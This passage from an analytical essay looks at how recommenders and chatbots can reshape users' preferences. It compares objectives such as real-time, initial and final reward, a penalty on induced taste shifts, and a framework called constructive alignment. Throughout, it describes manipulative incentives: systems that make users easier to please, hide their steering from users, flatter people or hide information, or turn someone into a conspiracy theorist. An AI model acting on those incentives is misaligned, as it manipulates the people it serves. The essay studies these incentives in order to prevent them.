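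The proof treats the ratings as given, but under mere exposure they depend on earlier recommendations. Suppose a person rates A at 1 and B at 0. If these ratings never change, an average rating of 0.80 requires showing A 80% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.50. Suppose instead that the person changes through mere exposure at a speed of 0.1, and that A and B have length 1 and share no features. A recommender that alternates between showing A 50 times and B 50 times also gets a long-run average of 0.80, because the person comes to like each item during its block and loses interest in the other. It shows both items equally often, so the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two items, even though the person sees only one item for 50 rounds at a time.

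Curmei and colleagues think it undesirable to change people's tastes for the sake of such a score. They also warn that a real algorithm might do so less visibly than theirs. Their recommender contains no equation for mere exposure, so a service could arrive at a similar recommender just by keeping whichever version scores best in live trials.

A fitted update rule would make the steering more efficient. Raising a person's rating of an item from 0 to 0.7, when the ceiling is 1, takes 12 exposures at the inconspicuous speed of 0.1 from the earlier example, but 80 at the conspicuous speed of 0.015. A system that aimed to shift tastes would therefore have an incentive to keep people from looking closely at what it shows them.

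Some researchers already design recommenders to change tastes. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes this field as "actively guiding user preference in a desired direction", with uses that range from countering filter bubbles to advertising. It notes that most earlier work does not make clear how the designers choose the targets. *ProRL* (2026) trains a recommender to lead users towards a target item, and one of its tests draws that item at random from those the user has never interacted with. This is a reasonable test of steering ability, but it selects the target without considering what the user would want to like.

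### Preferences as part of the decision problem

To analyse such systems, Carroll and colleagues introduced dynamic-reward Markov decision processes in 2024. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward from one fixed function. The dynamic version has five parts:

- the possible situations outside the person
- the person's possible preferences, which here include anything that affects their judgments, such as beliefs and moods
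- the actions open to the system
- the probabilities of the next situation and the next preferences, given the current ones and the action
- a separate reward function for each possible set of preferences.

Any of these reward functions can score any action, including actions taken while the person had other preferences. The model therefore does not define a best course of action until someone decides which preferences to use for scoring.

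Suppose a video service plans two weeks of programmes for a viewer who likes documentaries. What it shows in the first week determines the viewer's tastes in the second, and those tastes stay fixed after that. The table shows how much the viewer enjoys a week of each kind of programme.

| Viewer's tastes | Documentaries | Football | Celebrity gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, or after a week of documentaries | 5 | 3 | −5 |
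| After a week of football | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| After a week of gossip | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The next table gives the two-week totals. Scoring by current tastes means judging each week by the tastes the viewer has in that week.

| Plan for both weeks | Initial tastes | Current tastes | Final tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Football | 6 | **11** | 16 |
| Gossip | −10 | 5 | **20** |

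Each way of scoring ranks a different plan highest, and mixed plans do no better. The example assumes that the service knows exactly how the viewer's tastes will change, so the difference does not come from a poor model.

Scoring by current tastes has a further problem if the service learned the utilities from choices. Adding 7 to every utility in the last row of the first table would change none of the viewer's choices, since only differences between utilities affect them. But it would raise gossip's total by current tastes from 5 to 12, ahead of football. The service therefore can't learn from choices which plan is better, even after someone has decided that current tastes should count. Ratings would help only if an 8 meant the same thing before and after the change. Scoring by initial tastes avoids this problem because it uses a single utility function.

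### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when preferences change.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
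| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter the course of their preferences | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Still allows harmful influence, and limits what the system can do |
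| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that every objective either allows undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Their evidence is a set of small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice.

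Some of these objectives resemble those of existing methods. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time is optimised for something like real-time reward, because users click according to their preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to using final reward, so an answer that wins people over by flattery or by hiding information scores well.

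Shortening the planning horizon prevents only some kinds of influence. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy content, but once he believes it, each further showing gains 100. Leaving him alone gains 10 points per step. Over two steps, influencing him totals 0 points, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30. A system that plans only two steps ahead would therefore leave him alone. But a short horizon can encourage clickbait, which wins the next click but erodes trust, because only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

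ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, first rules out any policy that is worse than having no system under some set of preferences the person could come to have. From the remaining policies, it selects one that cannot be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. If the viewer would watch documentaries without the service, ParetoUD permits nothing else, because every other plan is worse under the viewer's initial tastes. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. That seems right wherever tastes conflict, but the rule does allow help that is beneficial under all of a person's possible preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no such help exists, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

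### Which preferences should count

A system that serves the preferences people had before they met it gains nothing by making those people easier to please. But some people start out with preferences that they would have good reason to give up. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences at the outset and keeps encouraging the unhealthy thought patterns he endorsed then. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that anchoring people to their present values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change.

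Serving a person's initial preferences can also mean changing the person in a way they will regret. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable.

Serving people's current preferences respects their right to change their minds. If someone who asked for help with healthy eating later orders fast food, the system complies. But this approach also gives the system an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases where preferences change once and irreversibly, that influence always becomes worthwhile over a long enough period if the person's average reward is higher afterwards. If a change loses 100 points of reward and then adds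 one extra point a day, the gains make up for the loss after 100 days, however much the person objected beforehand.

Another position is that a system should serve the preferences people would have after careful reflection with full information. This would exclude many preferences that rest on mistakes or momentary urges, but nobody can observe such reflective preferences, and perhaps nobody could ever have them. A designer has to guess them and may substitute their own values. Using people's later preferences instead assumes that their judgment has improved over time. Keswani and colleagues leave this open for judgments about kidney patients, where a later answer may reflect either deliberation or something that a system should ignore.

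A system could instead allow only changes that the person endorses. Carroll and colleagues mention preferences about one's own preferences as a useful addition to their model, which can express them only indirectly. Under this rule, whether a change is allowed depends on when the system asks. The documentary viewer would reject the gossip plan beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Requiring approval at both times would rule out the plan, but also any change that people can appreciate only after going through it.

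People's behaviour may contain some evidence of which changes they endorse. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore a recommendation on purpose, to protect their preferences from large shifts. For example, someone might skip a gossip video because they would enjoy it and come to want more. If real users do this, a model that assumes people dislike everything they ignore will get their preferences wrong.

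### Penalising induced shifts

In work on recommenders from 2021 and 2022, Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good changes. They instead list a few courses that a person's preferences could safely take, and penalise a recommender for departing from them:

distance = sum over time of (rating by actual tastes − rating by safe tastes)

Both ratings are of the items the person actually picked. The distance is large if the person likes these items only because the recommender has changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues use two safe courses. In one, tastes stay as they were at the start. In the other, tastes develop as they would have under a recommender that shows random items, which approximates having no recommender.

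The training objective adds up the scores by actual tastes and by both kinds of safe tastes. If the documentary viewer's tastes would not have changed without the service, the totals are 30 for documentaries, 23 for football and −15 for gossip. The penalty therefore changes the best choice from football to documentaries.

They tested this on simulated users who choose their preferences to suit the feed they expect. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender that plans ahead had an incentive to steer users towards those preferences. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated runs in which the recommenders could train directly on these users.

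| Recommender | Actual tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| No planning, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by showing items that users would not have liked at the start. The penalty prevented this but cut engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalised recommender's items also suited users' initial tastes better than their tastes at the time. This is a mild form of the problem with initial preferences, since the system partly serves tastes that users no longer have. The penalised recommender has the highest overall total, but this is weak evidence in its favour because no other recommender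 that planned ahead was rewarded for that total in training.

Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with their model for predicting preferences, which they had trained only on 7,500 simulated histories of feeds and choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but scored the harmful one too highly. It gave the unpenalised recommender trained on the learned model a total of 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right. An audit with such a model could therefore identify the worse of two recommenders but understate how bad it is.

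The random baseline also depends on how preferences change. If users' tastes change through mere exposure, showing them random items one at a time weakens those tastes. At a speed of 0.1, only about 10% of a taste remains after 22 items. Users with almost no tastes would rate everything near zero, so scores based on those tastes would barely differ between recommendations, and this part of the penalty would no longer protect users. Letting users pick from a random selection, as Carroll and colleagues do, should reduce this effect because they can keep choosing what they already like.

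### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran want to govern changes in preferences rather than prevent them. Their proposal, constructive alignment, distinguishes four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A system tries to improve people's well-being as best it can estimate it, subject to five conditions on how their preferences and beliefs develop:

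- Inner coherence limits the conflict between layers, for instance between a wish for quick entertainment and a commitment to study.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much people would regret the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences do not grow.
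- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping people's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

These conditions can correct for one another's weaknesses. The gossip plan passes the test of reflective endorsement because the viewer ends up loving gossip, but a strict limit on influence would block it. Kanwal and Tran let others choose the limits, distance measures and baseline, and say that these choices involve value judgments. They also acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor.

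Some of Kanwal and Tran's formulas do not yet match their descriptions in the text. For bounded influence, they compare a person's average preferences under the system with the average under the baseline. Suppose someone's political preference would stay at 0 under the baseline, but the system pushes it to either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is 0 in both cases, so the formula registers no influence. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the full probability distributions, which would detect the change.

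Their limit on the speed of change is flawed in a different way, because it restricts the size of the gap from the baseline at each moment, not how quickly the gap grows. A limit of 0.5 allows a sudden jump of 0.5 but forbids a change of 0.6 spread over ten years. Limiting the increase in the gap from one step to the next would fix this. The separate limit on total influence applies to the sum of the gaps over time, so any lasting change will eventually exceed it, even a small one that the person welcomes.

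Epistemic integrity is also stricter than it sounds, because it applies to every relevant belief at every step. If someone's belief is fully accurate, any conversation with even a slight chance of causing a misunderstanding raises the expected error and breaks the rule. A workable version would need to allow small risks, or weigh errors in one belief against improvements in others.

### What psychology can and cannot settle

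Knowing the mechanism behind a change helps with several of these decisions. If a listener skips a favourite song because of satiation, a system can leave the song out for a while and bring it back later. Because the change is temporary, the system doesn't need to decide whether the earlier or the later preference is the real one. If people have discovered how much they enjoy something, their later choices rest on better information, so there is a good argument for following those choices, provided the system did not select their experiences to mislead them.

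Mere exposure weakens the argument for following later preferences. When a service shows people A and they come to like it, their approval can't justify the recommendation if they would have come to like B just as much after seeing B, because the recommendation produced that approval. Researchers can detect this by randomly assigning what people see, but not by asking satisfied users.

A model that represents beliefs separately from tastes also lets a system score outcomes by what people would want if their beliefs were correct. The system then has less to gain from deceiving them. Carroll and colleagues caution that beliefs, moods and tastes are difficult to separate, and that deciding how each should count still requires value judgments.

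They illustrate the limits of any such model with Diana, who is lying on her sofa, tired. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, yet any rule that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

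Knowing the psychological cause of a change is also not enough to judge whether the change is legitimate. A parent who keeps serving vegetables and an advertiser who keeps showing a logo may both rely on mere exposure. Kanwal and Tran point out that Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires through habit, so a change can be legitimate without starting from reflection. Reflection can also be manipulated if a system picks the facts that a person reflects on. To judge such cases, a designer needs information that no update rule contains, such as whether the person asked for the change, whether they can stop it and who profits from it.
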